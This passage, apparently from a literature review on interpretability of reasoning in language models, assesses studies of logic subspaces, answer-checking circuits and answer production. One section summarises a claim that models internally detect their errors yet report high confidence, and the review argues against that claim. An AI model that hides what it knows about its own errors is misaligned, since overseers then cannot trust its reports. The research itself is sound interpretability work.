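The change between the two depths appears to be gradual. When Kean and Boix-Adsera kept only the rank-2 logic subspace in Qwen, performance on the sentence-or-nonwords task first recovered at layer 26, and word recall at layer 30. They trained a new subspace at each depth, so the directions may differ between layers. But the later subspaces evidently carry answers to questions unrelated to logic.

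The contrast was weaker in Gemma. Removing the last-layer subspace lowered accuracy with every set of labels, though it still affected 1/2 answers more than A/B answers. Kean and Boix-Adsera suggest that Gemma may use a more abstract output channel that several formats share. This is plausible, but general damage to the model's output would produce much the same pattern.

The layer-22 subspace isn't needed for MMLU questions with the same two digits, and *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) suggests a reason. In its multiple-choice experiments, models selected the winning option soon after processing the last option, and represented it by its content or position. They linked it to a symbol only close to the output. If Qwen works this way, an MMLU answer at layer 22 isn't yet stored as a digit, so an edit there could easily miss it.

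### A finished verdict would pass both tests

The layers before the edit run normally, so Qwen's first 21 layers might determine that an argument is invalid and encode this verdict in one or two directions. Keeping only those directions would then preserve the verdict but lose the answers to the control tasks, so the model would fail them. Removing the directions would make the model guess on syllogisms without affecting the other tasks. Kean and Boix-Adsera found these results, but they could occur without any logical inference in the subspace or after it.

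The timing fits this explanation. Linear probes could predict an argument's validity almost perfectly by layer 21 in Qwen, one layer before the highlighted subspace. Within that subspace, a straight line separates the activations for valid and invalid arguments.

The multiplication result supports the same conclusion. Han and colleagues count arithmetic, logic and code as formal reasoning, and found that replacing the activations of the neurons that mattered most for one formal task also harmed the others. Yet removing the logic subspace did not harm multiplication. Both findings would make sense if the tasks use overlapping sets of neurons but their results are written to different subspaces. However, the findings come from different models, and a model may recall one-digit products instead of computing them.

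Ranks of 1 and 2 don't show that the subspace carries only a verdict, because Kean and Boix-Adsera applied the projection at every token. A rank-1 subspace therefore preserves one number per token, or about 60 numbers for a 60-token prompt. One of these could encode that the second premise denies something, another could encode that it concerns the "then" part of the rule, and later attention steps could combine them. Repeating the retention test with the subspace kept only at the last token, and every other position set to the reference mean, would rule this out.

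### Reasoning, validation or verdict?

The case for calling it a reasoning subspace rests mostly on generalisation. The same directions work for new contents, phrasings and nonwords, and removing them also affects results on PrOntoQA. In Gemma, activations in a rank-2 logic subspace form clusters that match the different argument forms. This hints that the subspace carries more than a verdict of "valid" or "invalid", because a verdict alone would not distinguish modus ponens from modus tollens. However, these clusters could be left over from earlier computation, and later layers may not use them.

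The main problem with this label is that every training item offers a conclusion to check, so the experiments can't distinguish inference from validation.

Validation describes the task better, and Bertolazzi and colleagues provide some independent support for this. They could flip nearly all of Qwen2.5-32B's validity judgements by adding or subtracting a single vector in late layers, but almost none in early ones. The vectors worked equally well after the model had written out its reasoning. The inference is already in the text by then, so a direction that still controls the answer probably represents the judgement rather than the steps towards it. They also found that the directions for validity and factual truth overlap, which fits a more general role in judging.

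If validation is the right label for Kean and Boix-Adsera's subspace, removing it should also make models worse at judging whether a factual answer is correct. The control tasks they name as spared don't test this, because the model chooses or computes an answer rather than judging one it is given. The sentence-or-nonwords task comes closer, but there the model classifies text, and the task involves no claim that could be wrong.

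"Verdict", meaning the finished result "valid" or "invalid", is the most cautious of the three labels and probably the best for now. It accounts for the main results, the timing and the sparing of multiplication. It is also compatible with what Jang and colleagues found about depth. Halfway through the models they studied, a readout of whether an answer was correct worked almost equally well for the ordinary question (0.786 AUROC), for a negated question (0.783) and when "No" meant correct (0.781). At 90% of depth, the scores were 0.813, 0.632 and 0.648. Layer 22 of 36 is 61% of the way through, so a verdict there may not yet depend on how the model has to express it. This extrapolates from other models, and Jang and colleagues describe their result as a separation in the activations, not an account of the mechanism.

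The retention test complicates this picture because its projection also applies to the prompt's instruction that 1 means valid, reducing the activations at those tokens to one or two dimensions. The later layers therefore have little access to the instruction, but they still write the correct digit. Either the model had already applied the instruction by layer 22, or the later layers turn "valid" into "1" without using it. All the training prompts had the same instruction, so the search could have found directions that work in either way.

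### Experiments that would separate the labels

Testing a few new prompts would distinguish most of the possibilities. The table shows the expected effect of removing the layer-22 subspace in Qwen, depending on what that subspace carries.

| Prompt | Reasoning | Validation | Verdict on an argument | Choice of digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work out the desk's colour from a rule; answer 1 or 2 | Harm | No harm | No harm | Harm |
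| Judge a proposed answer to a factual question; answer 1 or 2 | No harm | Harm | No harm | Harm |
| Judge an argument; answer A or B | Harm | Harm | Harm | No harm |

Each column has a different pattern. The MMLU results already count against a general choice of digit at this layer. But Kean and Boix-Adsera varied the labels only for MMLU, and all their syllogisms used 1 and 2, so the subspace might still carry a choice of digit specific to arguments, which the third row would test.

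An experiment that needs less compute would keep only the subspace already found and reverse the instruction, so that 1 means invalid. If the subspace carries the verdict and later layers can't access the new instruction, they will still write 1 for valid arguments, and accuracy should fall towards 0%. If it carries the digit, accuracy should stay high. High accuracy would be harder to interpret, because the subspace might instead carry the verdict and enough of the instruction for later layers to apply it. The test should use only items that the intact model gets right with both instructions.

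Neither experiment would show whether any reasoning remains to be done after layer 22. To test this, one could interchange part of the subspace between two valid arguments, one in modus ponens, where the second premise affirms the "if" part, and one in modus tollens, where it denies the "then" part. If the subspace carries only the verdict, which is the same for both arguments, swapping any of its contents should leave the answer at "valid". But if it separately carries whether the premise affirms or denies and which part the premise is about, swapping only the former would give the first argument a premise that denies its "if" part. That form is invalid, so the answer should change from 1 to 2. A natural way to look for such a part of the subspace is to learn a second rotation inside it, as Geiger and colleagues did in BERT.

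Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One Mechanism for Many Mental Spaces*, used a similar design to separate a fact from a conclusion drawn from it. In their task, a rule assigns items to recipients by colour, and the model can report either the colour or the consequence of the rule. Interchanging a subspace trained on the reported colour always changed the report and almost never changed the consequence. Interchanging a subspace trained on the consequence had the opposite effect, and the two subspaces were nearly perpendicular. This is a true double dissociation, though in models of only about 3 billion parameters. It also illustrates the problem with the logic subspace. If changing the colour no longer changes the consequence, the model has probably already derived the consequence, so the second subspace may hold only the result.

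### Other reasoning subspaces

Several other 2026 papers report subspaces for logic or reasoning, but they define them differently. Fang, Thai and Lei (2026), in *Discovering a Shared Logical Subspace*, gave models proofs of the same problems in English and in symbols, averaged the activations over each proof, and found the 32 directions along which the two versions were most strongly correlated. They then amplified the part of each activation inside this subspace at one layer while the models wrote out their reasoning. Accuracy rose by 1.6 to 11.0 percentage points in all 20 combinations of five models and four sets of logic problems. In 11 of the 20, three worked examples in the prompt gave higher accuracy than this method.

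Fang and colleagues' "logical subspace" has little in common with Kean and Boix-Adsera's except the name. It comes from finished proofs, has at least 16 times as many dimensions, and passed a steering test rather than retention and ablation tests. The two versions of a proof share their subject matter (Tweety the bird appears in both), so the correlation may not come from logic. Fang and colleagues found that the subspace encodes meaning as well as logical structure.

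#### The format-agnostic reasoning subspace

In *Beyond Language*, Yuan and Su (2026) looked for directions that represent a type of reasoning regardless of how it is written. They chose 18 concepts, such as modus ponens and finding a greatest common divisor, and wrote three examples of each concept in each of six forms: English, Chinese, French, Python, mathematical notation and a structured list. They ran the resulting 324 texts through five base models with 1.6 to 8 billion parameters. They then averaged the last-token activations for each concept and applied PCA to the 18 averages, keeping 10 components.

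There is reasonable evidence that some information about the concepts is shared across formats. Probes trained to name the concept in one format were right 33–60% of the time in another, compared with 5.6% for guessing. The signal that distinguished concepts peaked at depths ranging from layer 8 of 32 in Mistral-7B to layer 21 of 36 in Qwen2.5-3B, so it is strongest in the first half or the middle of a model.

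The causal evidence is much weaker than it first appears. Yuan and Su swapped the contents of the 10-dimensional subspace between two formats of the same concept, and 90–96% of the ten most likely next tokens stayed the same. Replacing the whole activation preserved 44–56%, and replacing the top 10 ordinary principal components preserved 60–74%. But replacing 10 random dimensions preserved about 99%. An edit with no effect would score 100% on this measure, and a swap between two versions of the same concept should change very little if the subspace ignores format. The result therefore supports calling the subspace "format-agnostic" better than it supports calling it "reasoning". Swapping the contents between different concepts and predicting the new output would be a stronger test.

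Removing the subspace changed the models' predictions by a KL divergence of 0.05–0.43, compared with 0.70–2.02 for removing five directions that encode format. Yuan and Su also report 95% confidence intervals for the share of tokens preserved, but in all five models the interval lies entirely below the estimate (for example, 0.82–0.89 for an estimate of 0.904). The estimates and intervals must come from different calculations, so the intervals are of little use.

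The larger problem is that the models didn't have to reason. Each text was meant to include its own conclusion, as in "Therefore the ground is wet", and Yuan and Su didn't measure how accurately the models drew any inference. The Python version of modus ponens even defines a function called `modus_ponens`. So the subspace may represent the topic of a text rather than any reasoning by the model.

#### The conceptual subspace

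In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models a problem to work out. Each prompt contained up to 48 descriptions of everyday objects, each paired with the object's name, and then a new description whose object the model had to name. Llama-3.1-70B named 74.6% of the objects correctly after one example and 88.0% after 24.

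The researchers searched layers 38–79 of the model's 80 for a consistent subspace, one in which the same objects have matching positions at each layer. They kept every dimension that was more consistent than chance would explain, about 1,180 of 8,192. *Emergent Structured Representations Support In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, the conference version of the paper, describes the subspace as emerging in "intermediate layers".

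Their interventions were more demanding than Yuan and Su's. They corrupted the description in the query, then restored only the subspace's original contents. This recovered 98% of the right answer's lost log-probability at layer 42 and 82% at layer 78. They also took the difference between two objects' positions in one prompt and added it, after a suitable rotation, to a run with other examples. This pushed the model's answer from one object towards the other, and random subspaces of the same size had much less effect.

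Keeping only the subspace preserved nearly normal performance until the final layers. Removing it lowered the log-probability of the right answer by more than 1 at the most affected layers, so the probability fell by over 60%. But performance didn't collapse, and Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has other ways to reach the answer. Removing the subspace did less damage when the prompt contained more examples.

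| | Kean and Boix-Adsera | Yuan and Su | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Judge an argument | None; the texts state their conclusions | Name the object that fits a description |
| Size of subspace | 1 of 3,840 and 2 of 4,096 dimensions | 10 of 1,600–4,096 | About 1,180 of 8,192 |
| Keeping only the subspace | 96–99% accuracy | Not tested | Near normal until the final layers |
| Removing it | Accuracy falls to chance | Small change in predictions | Clear drop, no collapse |
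| Effect of removal on other tasks | Mostly none | Not tested | Not tested |

Only Kean and Boix-Adsera tested whether the model could still perform other tasks, so theirs is the only one of the three with evidence of selectivity. There is a stronger case that the conceptual subspace carries content the model uses flexibly, but naming an object from its description may be closer to recall than to inference.

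The difference in size is also limited evidence about reasoning, because the tasks differ in how many answers they allow. A syllogism has two possible answers, which one direction can distinguish. The object-naming task draws on 1,854 concepts, and a subspace that carries the answer needs enough dimensions to tell them apart. Xu and colleagues also weren't looking for the smallest sufficient subspace. Kean and Boix-Adsera's low ranks may therefore reflect the two-way answer more than any compactness of logic itself. Running the MVS search on logic problems with dozens of possible conclusions would help to test this explanation.

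## Isolating validation: how models check an answer

Arithmetic separates reasoning from validation more clearly than syllogisms do. A model can complete "5 + 8 =", which requires computing the sum, or judge whether "5 + 8 = 16" is right. Both prompts involve the same sum, so researchers can compare where in the model each task happens. In small models, the check happens in earlier layers than the calculation.

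### Checking a sum in four small models

In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) studied four models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. They wrote short word problems with solutions such as "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples", and the models had to label each solution as valid or invalid. They paired each correct prompt with one that had a single wrong number, either in the sum ("5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples") or in the final answer ("5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 16 apples"). They generated 6,000 pairs for each combination of eight wordings and two error types.

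To find the parts of the model that respond to the error, they used edge attribution patching. An edge is a connection from one component's output to another's input, for example from an attention head to a later MLP. Replacing the activation on every edge in turn would take a separate run for each, so the method estimates the effect from a gradient:

$$\text{score} = \left|(z_{\text{error}} - z_{\text{correct}})\cdot\frac{\partial P}{\partial z}\right|$$

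Here $z$ is the activation on the edge in each prompt of the pair, and $P$ is the model's score for "invalid" minus its score for "valid". An edge scores highly if the error changes its activation and that change would move the model's answer. The researchers added edges in order of score until the circuit they formed could alone reproduce 99–101% of the full model's difference between the two prompts. This took 100 to 900 edges, less than 0.1% of the total. Because the gradient gives only a linear estimate of each edge's effect, the circuit may miss some components.

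Most of the retained edges were in the middle layers, at the position of the final number. A smaller group was in the higher layers, at the last token of the prompt, and mainly connected MLP steps to the output. The middle-layer edges probably do the checking, and the higher-layer edges probably handle answer production by turning the result into a word.

### Consistency heads

Qwen2.5-1.5B reads each digit as a separate token. In layer 12 of 28, one attention head links the digits of the final answer to those of the sum. If the answer and the sum are both 16, attention is high between both pairs of matching digits. If one is 16 and the other 13, attention is high between the two 1s but not between the 6 and the 3. Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues call heads of this kind consistency heads, and they found several in every model they tested.

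Such a head compares two numbers in the text without computing 5 + 8. It should therefore miss an error that appears twice, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples." The table shows how the models did on these consistent errors. A pair counts as right only if the model rejects the wrong solution and accepts the correct one, so random guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Layers with consistency heads | Pairs right, one wrong number | Pairs right, consistent error |
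|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 12–13 of 28 | 59–61% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 13 of 28 | 99% | 3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4–10 of 28 | 86–88% | 12% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 10–16 of 32 | 89–90% | 41% |

Qwen2.5-Math was nearly perfect when the numbers disagreed but the worst of the four models when they agreed. Three models scored well below 25% because they tended to accept the wrong solution.

The researchers then copied the consistency heads' attention patterns from a prompt with a mismatch into a prompt with a consistent error. Accuracy rose substantially in all four models. But they also multiplied the patterns by 3.1 to 3.4. A head's attention weights normally add up to 1, so no real prompt could produce the scaled patterns. They describe making the edit in the prompts with wrong solutions, where any push towards "invalid" raises accuracy. The experiment is good evidence that the heads can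 influence the verdict, but it is closer to steering than to a clean interchange intervention.

### The validation gap

All four models completed the sums with 100% accuracy, so they could compute the correct result, but they seem to do so too late for the consistency heads to use it. The circuits for completing a sum lie mainly in the higher layers, and in most of the models linear probes could read the correct result only there. A head in layer 12 can read only what earlier tokens' activations contain on entering that layer, so it cannot use a result that first appears around layer 22.

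Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues tested this explanation by moving the result to an earlier layer. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, they took the layer-22 activation at the first digit of the stated sum and added it to the layer-1 activation at the second digit. If the prompt contains "16" but the correct sum is 13, the model's late layers at the "1" should favour 3 as the next digit. Adding this activation at the "6" gives the consistency heads a mismatch to detect. Accuracy on consistent errors rose by about 81 percentage points, and accuracy on solutions with an error only in the sum did not fall markedly. A transfer of this kind significantly improved three of the four models.

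An activation from an unrelated sum would be a useful control, because adding almost anything to the "6" might stop it from matching the other 6. Still, Phi-3-Mini's results also fit the timing explanation. It was the only model in which probes had much success reading the correct result in the middle layers, and it caught far more of the consistent errors than any other model.

These models therefore seem to start by checking whether the numbers in the text agree, which takes less computation, instead of computing a result and checking the proposed answer against it. The evidence covers only sums of two single digits in small models, and a larger model might compute such an easy result much earlier.

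### Verification in the CountDown task

Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, studied a model that checks its own attempts at CountDown, a puzzle that asks for a way to combine some numbers to reach a target. For example, 20, 14 and 40 can be combined to reach 28 as 40 × 14 / 20. They trained the model, Qwen2.5-3B, on the puzzle with reinforcement learning. It writes out one attempt after another and marks each as "(this works)" or, in this example, "(not 28)". This fixed format makes it easy to examine the activation just before each verdict.

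In the last few of the model's 36 layers, the logit lens shows words such as "success" and "yes" after a correct attempt, and words for "not" and "does not conform", often in Chinese, after a wrong one. To find the source of these words, Lee and colleagues looked at the MLPs, whose outputs are weighted sums of fixed vectors, one per neuron. In every layer, they picked the 50 vectors closest to a probe's direction for "solution found". Many of the vectors picked in the second half of the model promote words such as "correct".

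These vectors look like a late-layer validation mechanism, but switching them off did not change the model's verdict. Averaged over 300 correct attempts, the probability of "this" fell from 0.98 to 0.70 (a figure caption in the paper gives 0.54), and "this" was still the most likely token. Switching off the matching vectors for failure as well had a larger effect. In this model, an inactive neuron usually has a slightly negative value instead of zero, so inactive "failure" vectors slightly favour a verdict of success.

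Attention heads mattered far more. Lee and colleagues found that 33 of the model's 576 heads directed at least 10% of their attention to the target number when an attempt was correct. Most were in the first half of the model. With all 33 switched off, the model almost always failed to recognise its correct solutions and kept searching. Switching off just three heads, all in layer 17, had nearly the same effect and cut the activity of most of the late "success" vectors to around zero or below.

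Lee and colleagues chose the three heads by calculating from the weights how strongly each head's output would activate the success vectors. Other scoring rules gave different sets of heads, and turning those off also disabled verification. The researchers don't claim to have found the full circuit.

It is also unclear what the heads contribute. Lee and colleagues describe them as attending to earlier occurrences of the current token, which would mean that the attention step itself compares the attempt with the target, much as consistency heads compare digits. Alternatively, the heads might fetch the target number so that a later MLP can make the comparison. Disabling the heads would stop verification in both cases, but measuring their attention to the target after wrong attempts could distinguish them. That attention should be low if the heads match numbers and high if they fetch the target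 regardless.

### Why a late signal can have an earlier cause

A small example shows how late vectors can carry a verdict without being its source. Suppose the model writes "this" whenever the amount along a verdict direction exceeds 1. The layer-17 heads write 3 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, and the late MLPs then add two-thirds of the amount they read. For a correct attempt, the amounts are:

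| | After the heads | After the late MLPs | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 3 | 5 | "this works" |
| Late MLPs off | 3 | 3 | "this works" |
| Heads off | 0 | 0 | "not 28" |

The verdict originates at layer 17 but is easiest to read in the late layers, because the gap between correct and wrong attempts has grown from 3 to 5 by then. The attention heads write the verdict to the residual stream, and the late MLPs amplify it and help turn it into words. The verdict remains in the residual stream if these MLPs are removed, but not if the heads are removed.

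Probes can also detect whether an attempt is correct in layers before those that cause the model's verdict. In the CountDown model, probes usually distinguished correct attempts from wrong ones with over 90% accuracy after the first few layers, long before layer 17. They may have relied on surface differences between the attempts, or on an early comparison that contributes little to the verdict. Either way, the layer where a probe starts to work doesn't show where the model checks its answer.

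The same caution applies to *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), which reports probes that predict whether a model's own arithmetic is right. The probes perform near chance in the earlier layers and reach 80–90% accuracy in the final ones. Such probes need information about the correct result, which also became readable late in most of the models that Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues studied. Their late accuracy could therefore come from the model calculating the result, even if it does no checking in those layers.

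A late rise in general activity doesn't point to checking either. In *The Tell-Tale Norm*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) found that features associated with reasoning and the length of the activation vector both peak in the last quarter of the layers in Qwen3 models. They chose the features by comparing responses with and without written reasoning, so the features indicate how strongly the model is in a reasoning mode, not whether its answer is right. Some of the added length may also come from answer production, since Lombardo and colleagues found that the layers that write the winning token make much larger additions than earlier ones.

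### Written solutions as trajectories

Writing out the reasoning removes the timing problem, because every layer at later tokens can use a result that is already in the text. The model could then check its work at many points in a long solution.

In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) asked three versions of Llama-3.1-8B (the base model, an instruction-tuned model and a reasoning model) to solve grade-school mathematics problems in numbered steps. They recorded the activation just before each step and just before the final answer, and they treat this sequence of activations as a path, or trajectory.

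Linear classifiers could identify which step was about to begin. For step 1, their accuracy was above 99% at every layer, but for step 5 it passed 90% only after layer 6 of 32. Sun and colleagues call the regions that the classifiers separate "step-specific subspaces", but they did not isolate small sets of directions and test them by retention or ablation. The classifiers also reached 83–93% accuracy at the best layers when the instruction-tuned model chose its own format, so they don't depend only on the word "Step". They may still reflect how far the model has got through its solution more than what it is working out.

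The paths of correct and incorrect solutions separated only towards the end. In the final layer of the instruction-tuned model, the average distance between the activations before steps 1 and 2 was 170.1 for correct solutions and 169.8 for incorrect ones. Between the last step and the final answer, the averages were 115.0 and 101.6. A classifier trained on these late steps predicted whether the answer would be right before the model wrote it, with an AUROC of up to 0.87 at layer 29. A classifier trained on early steps reached about 0.63. Predicting from the number of steps alone gave 0.65, so solution length alone doesn't explain the late-step result.

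"Late" here refers to position in the written solution, not depth in the model. The classifier's AUROC averaged 0.83 across all layers, so layer 29 was only slightly better than average. This is weak evidence for a validation subspace in the late layers.

The classifier also transferred poorly. Its AUROC fell to 0.73 on harder mathematics problems, 0.64 on MMLU, and 0.60 on the original type of problem when the model could choose its own format. The classifier more likely learned how solutions in one format tend to go wrong than a general judgement that the solution is wrong, which should still be detectable when the format changes.

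Sun and colleagues also tried to use the signal to improve answers. When the classifier predicted a wrong answer, they made the model write another step. This corrected 26 of the 90 wrong solutions the classifier flagged but made 14 correct ones wrong, for a net gain of 0.9 percentage points over the whole test set.

A second method steered the activations back towards the average path of correct solutions whenever they strayed too far. Accuracy rose from 75.4% to 83.0% on six-step problems and from 67.7% to 75.4% on seven-step ones, but hardly changed on shorter problems. The seven-step percentages match 44 and 49 right answers out of 65, so that gain may come from only five problems. More importantly, the researchers' code compared each path with the average, so although the improvement shows that the path affects the answer, it doesn't show that the model makes any such comparison itself.

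### Clusters of reasoning operations

In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied what kind of step the model was taking, whereas a trajectory describes how far a solution has progressed. They had GPT-5 label passages from mathematical solutions with categories based on George Pólya's book *How to Solve It*. The main analysis used eight categories, including recalling a formula, deduction and arithmetic.

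In Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma4-31B, passages of the same kind formed clusters that were clearest in the middle layers. Classifiers trained on Qwen3-8B's activations reached an average AUROC of 0.937, compared with 0.849 for the best classifier that used only the words and 0.718 for one that used only the passage's position in the solution. The labels are somewhat noisy, since GPT-5 agreed with the majority of human annotators on 76% of 84 sampled passages.

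Mistakes had little effect on the clusters. In solutions where Qwen3-8B reached a wrong answer, the classifiers scored 0.955 on passages that contained a factual error and 0.971 on passages that did not. The activations apparently encode the type of a step, such as arithmetic, almost as clearly when the step is wrong, so type and correctness seem to be largely separate pieces of information.

None of the eight categories is a form of checking, so these results don't show whether validation has its own cluster. The full set of labels includes "strategy validation" and "error detection", which GPT-5 assigned to 490 and 161 of Qwen3-8B's passages. Testing for a validation cluster in this model should be feasible, since one of the eight categories in the main analysis, breaking a problem into parts, had only 285 passages. Like the original analysis, the test would need controls for wording, because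 passages that check something often contain words such as "wait" and "verify".

### Predicting an error is not detecting one

To check an answer, a model has to compare it with something and then act on the result. An activation can predict errors even if the model makes no such comparison. Models fail more often on hard problems, so any activation that reflects difficulty will also predict errors.

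In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict wrong answers to mathematics problems in nine models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probe's AUROC was 0.79 after the first step of a solution and 0.95 at the end. A classifier that used only the text of the first step scored 0.59. When the researchers asked the model how confident it was, it gave wrong solutions an average of 4.55 out of 5, nearly as much as right ones (4.87). Yuan and colleagues conclude that models detect their errors internally but don't report them.

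Their own controls make this doubtful. To rule out the effect of problem difficulty, they compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem. Wrong solutions received higher error scores in four ordinary models, but each comparison used only 13 to 24 problems, and in Qwen2.5-14B the difference was just 0.13 standard deviations. In a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, wrong solutions received slightly lower error scores than right ones.

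The probe was also poor at choosing between solutions. Qwen2.5-3B wrote 12 solutions to each problem, and the one with the lowest probe error score was right 62% of the time, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for the most common answer. At least one of the 12 was right for 88% of problems, which is the highest score any selection method could have reached. The probe's high AUROC across different problems probably comes largely from detecting which problems are hard.

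Yuan and colleagues call the signal "diagnostic, not causal" because none of their four attempts to use it improved accuracy much. For example, removing the probe's direction during generation raised accuracy by at most 4 percentage points. Blending in activations from a correct solution at equal weight cut Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy to 0%.

These failures don't show whether the model uses the signal. Mixing activations from two texts could disrupt almost any computation. A model's judgement that a step is wrong can also affect its behaviour without correcting the step. For example, erasing its judgement that "5 + 8 = 16" is wrong would not change 16 to 13. A better test would edit the signal and then ask the model whether the solution is correct, or count how often it revises its work.

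### Checking in larger reasoning models

Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) come closer to this test in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*. They inserted arithmetic errors, such as 3 + 4 = 6, into the written reasoning of Qwen3-4B and three DeepSeek-R1 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. On grade-school problems, the R1 models openly corrected the error less than 6% of the time. In 55–78% of cases, their reasoning ended in a wrong conclusion but their final answer was right. Qwen3-4B openly corrected the error in 43% of cases, and in 20% it gave the right final answer after a wrong conclusion.

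Silent recovery was much rarer when the models made their own mistakes. It occurred on at most 1.9% of all problems, or roughly 5–11% of the grade-school problems on which the reasoning had gone wrong. One likely reason is that a model's own mistakes tend to occur on problems it can't solve, whereas the researchers could insert errors into problems it can easily solve. The model might then solve an easy problem again while writing the final answer, without detecting the error. Phan and colleagues tried to rule this out by hiding the question, and silent recovery persisted, but the reasoning may repeat enough of the question for the model to solve the problem again.

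They next computed a "critique vector" by taking the average activation over the final answer in runs with an inserted error and subtracting the average in ordinary runs. Both sets of runs ended in correct answers. Under the logit lens, the vector promotes words such as "wrongly" and "Nope" in Qwen3-4B and "Wait" and "however" in R1-32B. Adding the vector made the models better at identifying mistakes, and subtracting it made them worse.

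This steering result is causal evidence about checking behaviour, which the trajectory and error-awareness studies lack. But a vector that promotes "Wait" and "Nope" could help a model catch more errors just by making it object more often, so the number of correct solutions it rejects matters as much as the number of errors it finds. The model also may not normally use this direction, a caveat that applies to any steering result.

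Larger models may have more than one way to check an answer. When Lee and colleagues repeated their CountDown experiment on a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, the smallest effective set they found had 351 of its 1,920 heads. With these switched off, the model usually marked a correct attempt as wrong but then corrected itself with a sentence beginning "Wait". The three-head result may therefore depend on training a small model for a single task, especially as the same three heads were less effective in the base model.

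Detecting a problem may also be separate from saying so in the text. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes 146 episodes in which Llama-3.3-70B went off topic and then corrected itself. Sparse-autoencoder features associated with self-correction were already active during the off-topic text. Activity in features for backtracking language rose as the correction approached and peaked just after it began. These timings are across tokens, not layers, and going off topic is different from getting an answer wrong.

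### How far validation is a late-layer job

The best causal evidence places the comparison near the middle of the model or earlier. The consistency heads are in layers 12–13 of 28 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and even earlier in Llama-3.2-3B, and the three CountDown heads are in layer 17 of 36. The late layers pass on the result, strengthen it and turn it into a word. A search confined to the late layers can find a subspace whose removal destroys the model's ability to judge an answer, as Kean and Boix-Adsera may have done at layer 22 of 36, but it will probably miss the comparison.

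Probes do not work best at a consistent depth. Yuan and colleagues report that their error signal is concentrated 70–85% of the way through the model, but the best layers they list range from layer 8 of 32 in Phi-3.5-mini to layer 27 of 28 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Phan and colleagues' classifiers worked best about 60% of the way through three of their four models. With AUROCs of almost 1, though, the best layer may be only marginally better than its neighbours.

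Validation could also appear near the middle layers because of the tasks. In both the arithmetic and the CountDown experiments, the model can check an answer by matching two numbers that are already in the text. If it has to work out the right answer itself, it can't finish the check until that answer is available. If the answer to 5 + 8 becomes readable only around layer 22 of 28, the model must either compare it with the proposed answer in the last few layers or write it down and check at a later token. Validation could therefore happen in the late layers, at least for answers the model has to recompute.

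Consistent errors could be used to test this. Researchers could select errors that a larger model reliably detects without writing out its reasoning, then swap activations between each wrong solution and the matching correct one, one layer at a time. Reversing the meaning of the response labels in half the prompts would separate the verdict from the output word. The check would be complete by the earliest layer at which swapping a small subspace transfers the verdict and not just one of the numbers.

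## Isolating answer production: how a result becomes an output token

After a model has computed a result or checked an answer, it still has to convert the outcome into an output token. In the syllogism experiments on Qwen3-8B, a subspace at the last layer carried the choice between "1" and "2". Several 2026 studies of other tasks mostly place this step in the last third of the layers, but they provide less evidence that it has a dedicated subspace.

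### The margin over competing tokens

The model's top choice is the token whose unembedding row has the highest dot product with the final vector. Suppose the row for "1" is $(1, 0)$ and the row for "2" is $(0.6, 0.8)$. If the final vector is $(5, 1)$, "1" scores 5 and "2" scores 3.8, so "1" wins. If the vector's second entry rises from 1 to 3, "1" still scores 5 but "2" now scores 5.4 and wins. The projection onto the row for "1" is the same in both cases. As Guda points out, the winner depends on a margin. A token wins only if its score beats every other token's, and no single projection can show whether it does.

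Doubling the final vector doubles every score, so the same token still scores highest. In the first example, the lead of "1" over "2" grows from 1.2 to 2.4, and its probability relative to "2" rises from 77% to 92%. The vector's direction therefore determines which token scores highest, and its length affects only the model's confidence. In most current models, length has little effect even on confidence, because the model rescales the vector to a standard length just before the unembedding.

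### Angle and length in the late layers

Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, tested whether direction also matters more than length in earlier layers. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B 144 prompts of the form "Four months from May is". When they compared only the scores of the twelve months, the models were right on 95%, 85% and 70% of the prompts, respectively.

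They made two kinds of edit, one layer at a time. The first changed an input by adding, at the word "May", the average activation for another month minus the average for May. The second changed the prediction by adding, at the last token, the average activation for prompts where the model predicted some other month minus the average for prompts where it predicted the current answer. Editing the input worked mainly in the first two-thirds of the layers, and editing the prediction worked mainly in the last third.

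The input edit presumably stops working once the last token has gathered what it needs from "May", so its failure in late layers indicates by which layer the information has moved between tokens. The prediction edit is more relevant to answer production but doesn't isolate it. The answer to every prompt is the name of a month, so an activation that carries the result of the calculation would respond to the edit in the same way as one that carries the choice of word. Asking for the month's number in half the prompts would help separate the two.

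Haim and McNamee then tested ordinary text, using 1,000 Wikipedia passages of each length they studied. They compared pairs of passages by their activations at the fourth token from the end. In early layers, the angle between two activations was unrelated to how much the model's predictions differed. In the last third of layers, smaller angles went with more similar predictions. Straight-line distance, which also depends on the activations' magnitudes, showed no stable relationship at any depth. Angles had this advantage only when the tokens differed. When all the activations came from the same token, a final full stop, both measures tracked the predictions increasingly well with depth.

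In the last experiment, Haim and McNamee used the months again. They changed either the direction or the length of an activation and kept the other fixed.

| Edit | At the input month or interval | At the last token |
|---|---|---|
| Direction and length | Works in roughly the first two-thirds | Works in roughly the last third |
| Direction only | Fails at every layer | Works in roughly the last third |
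| Length only | Fails at every layer | Fails at every layer |

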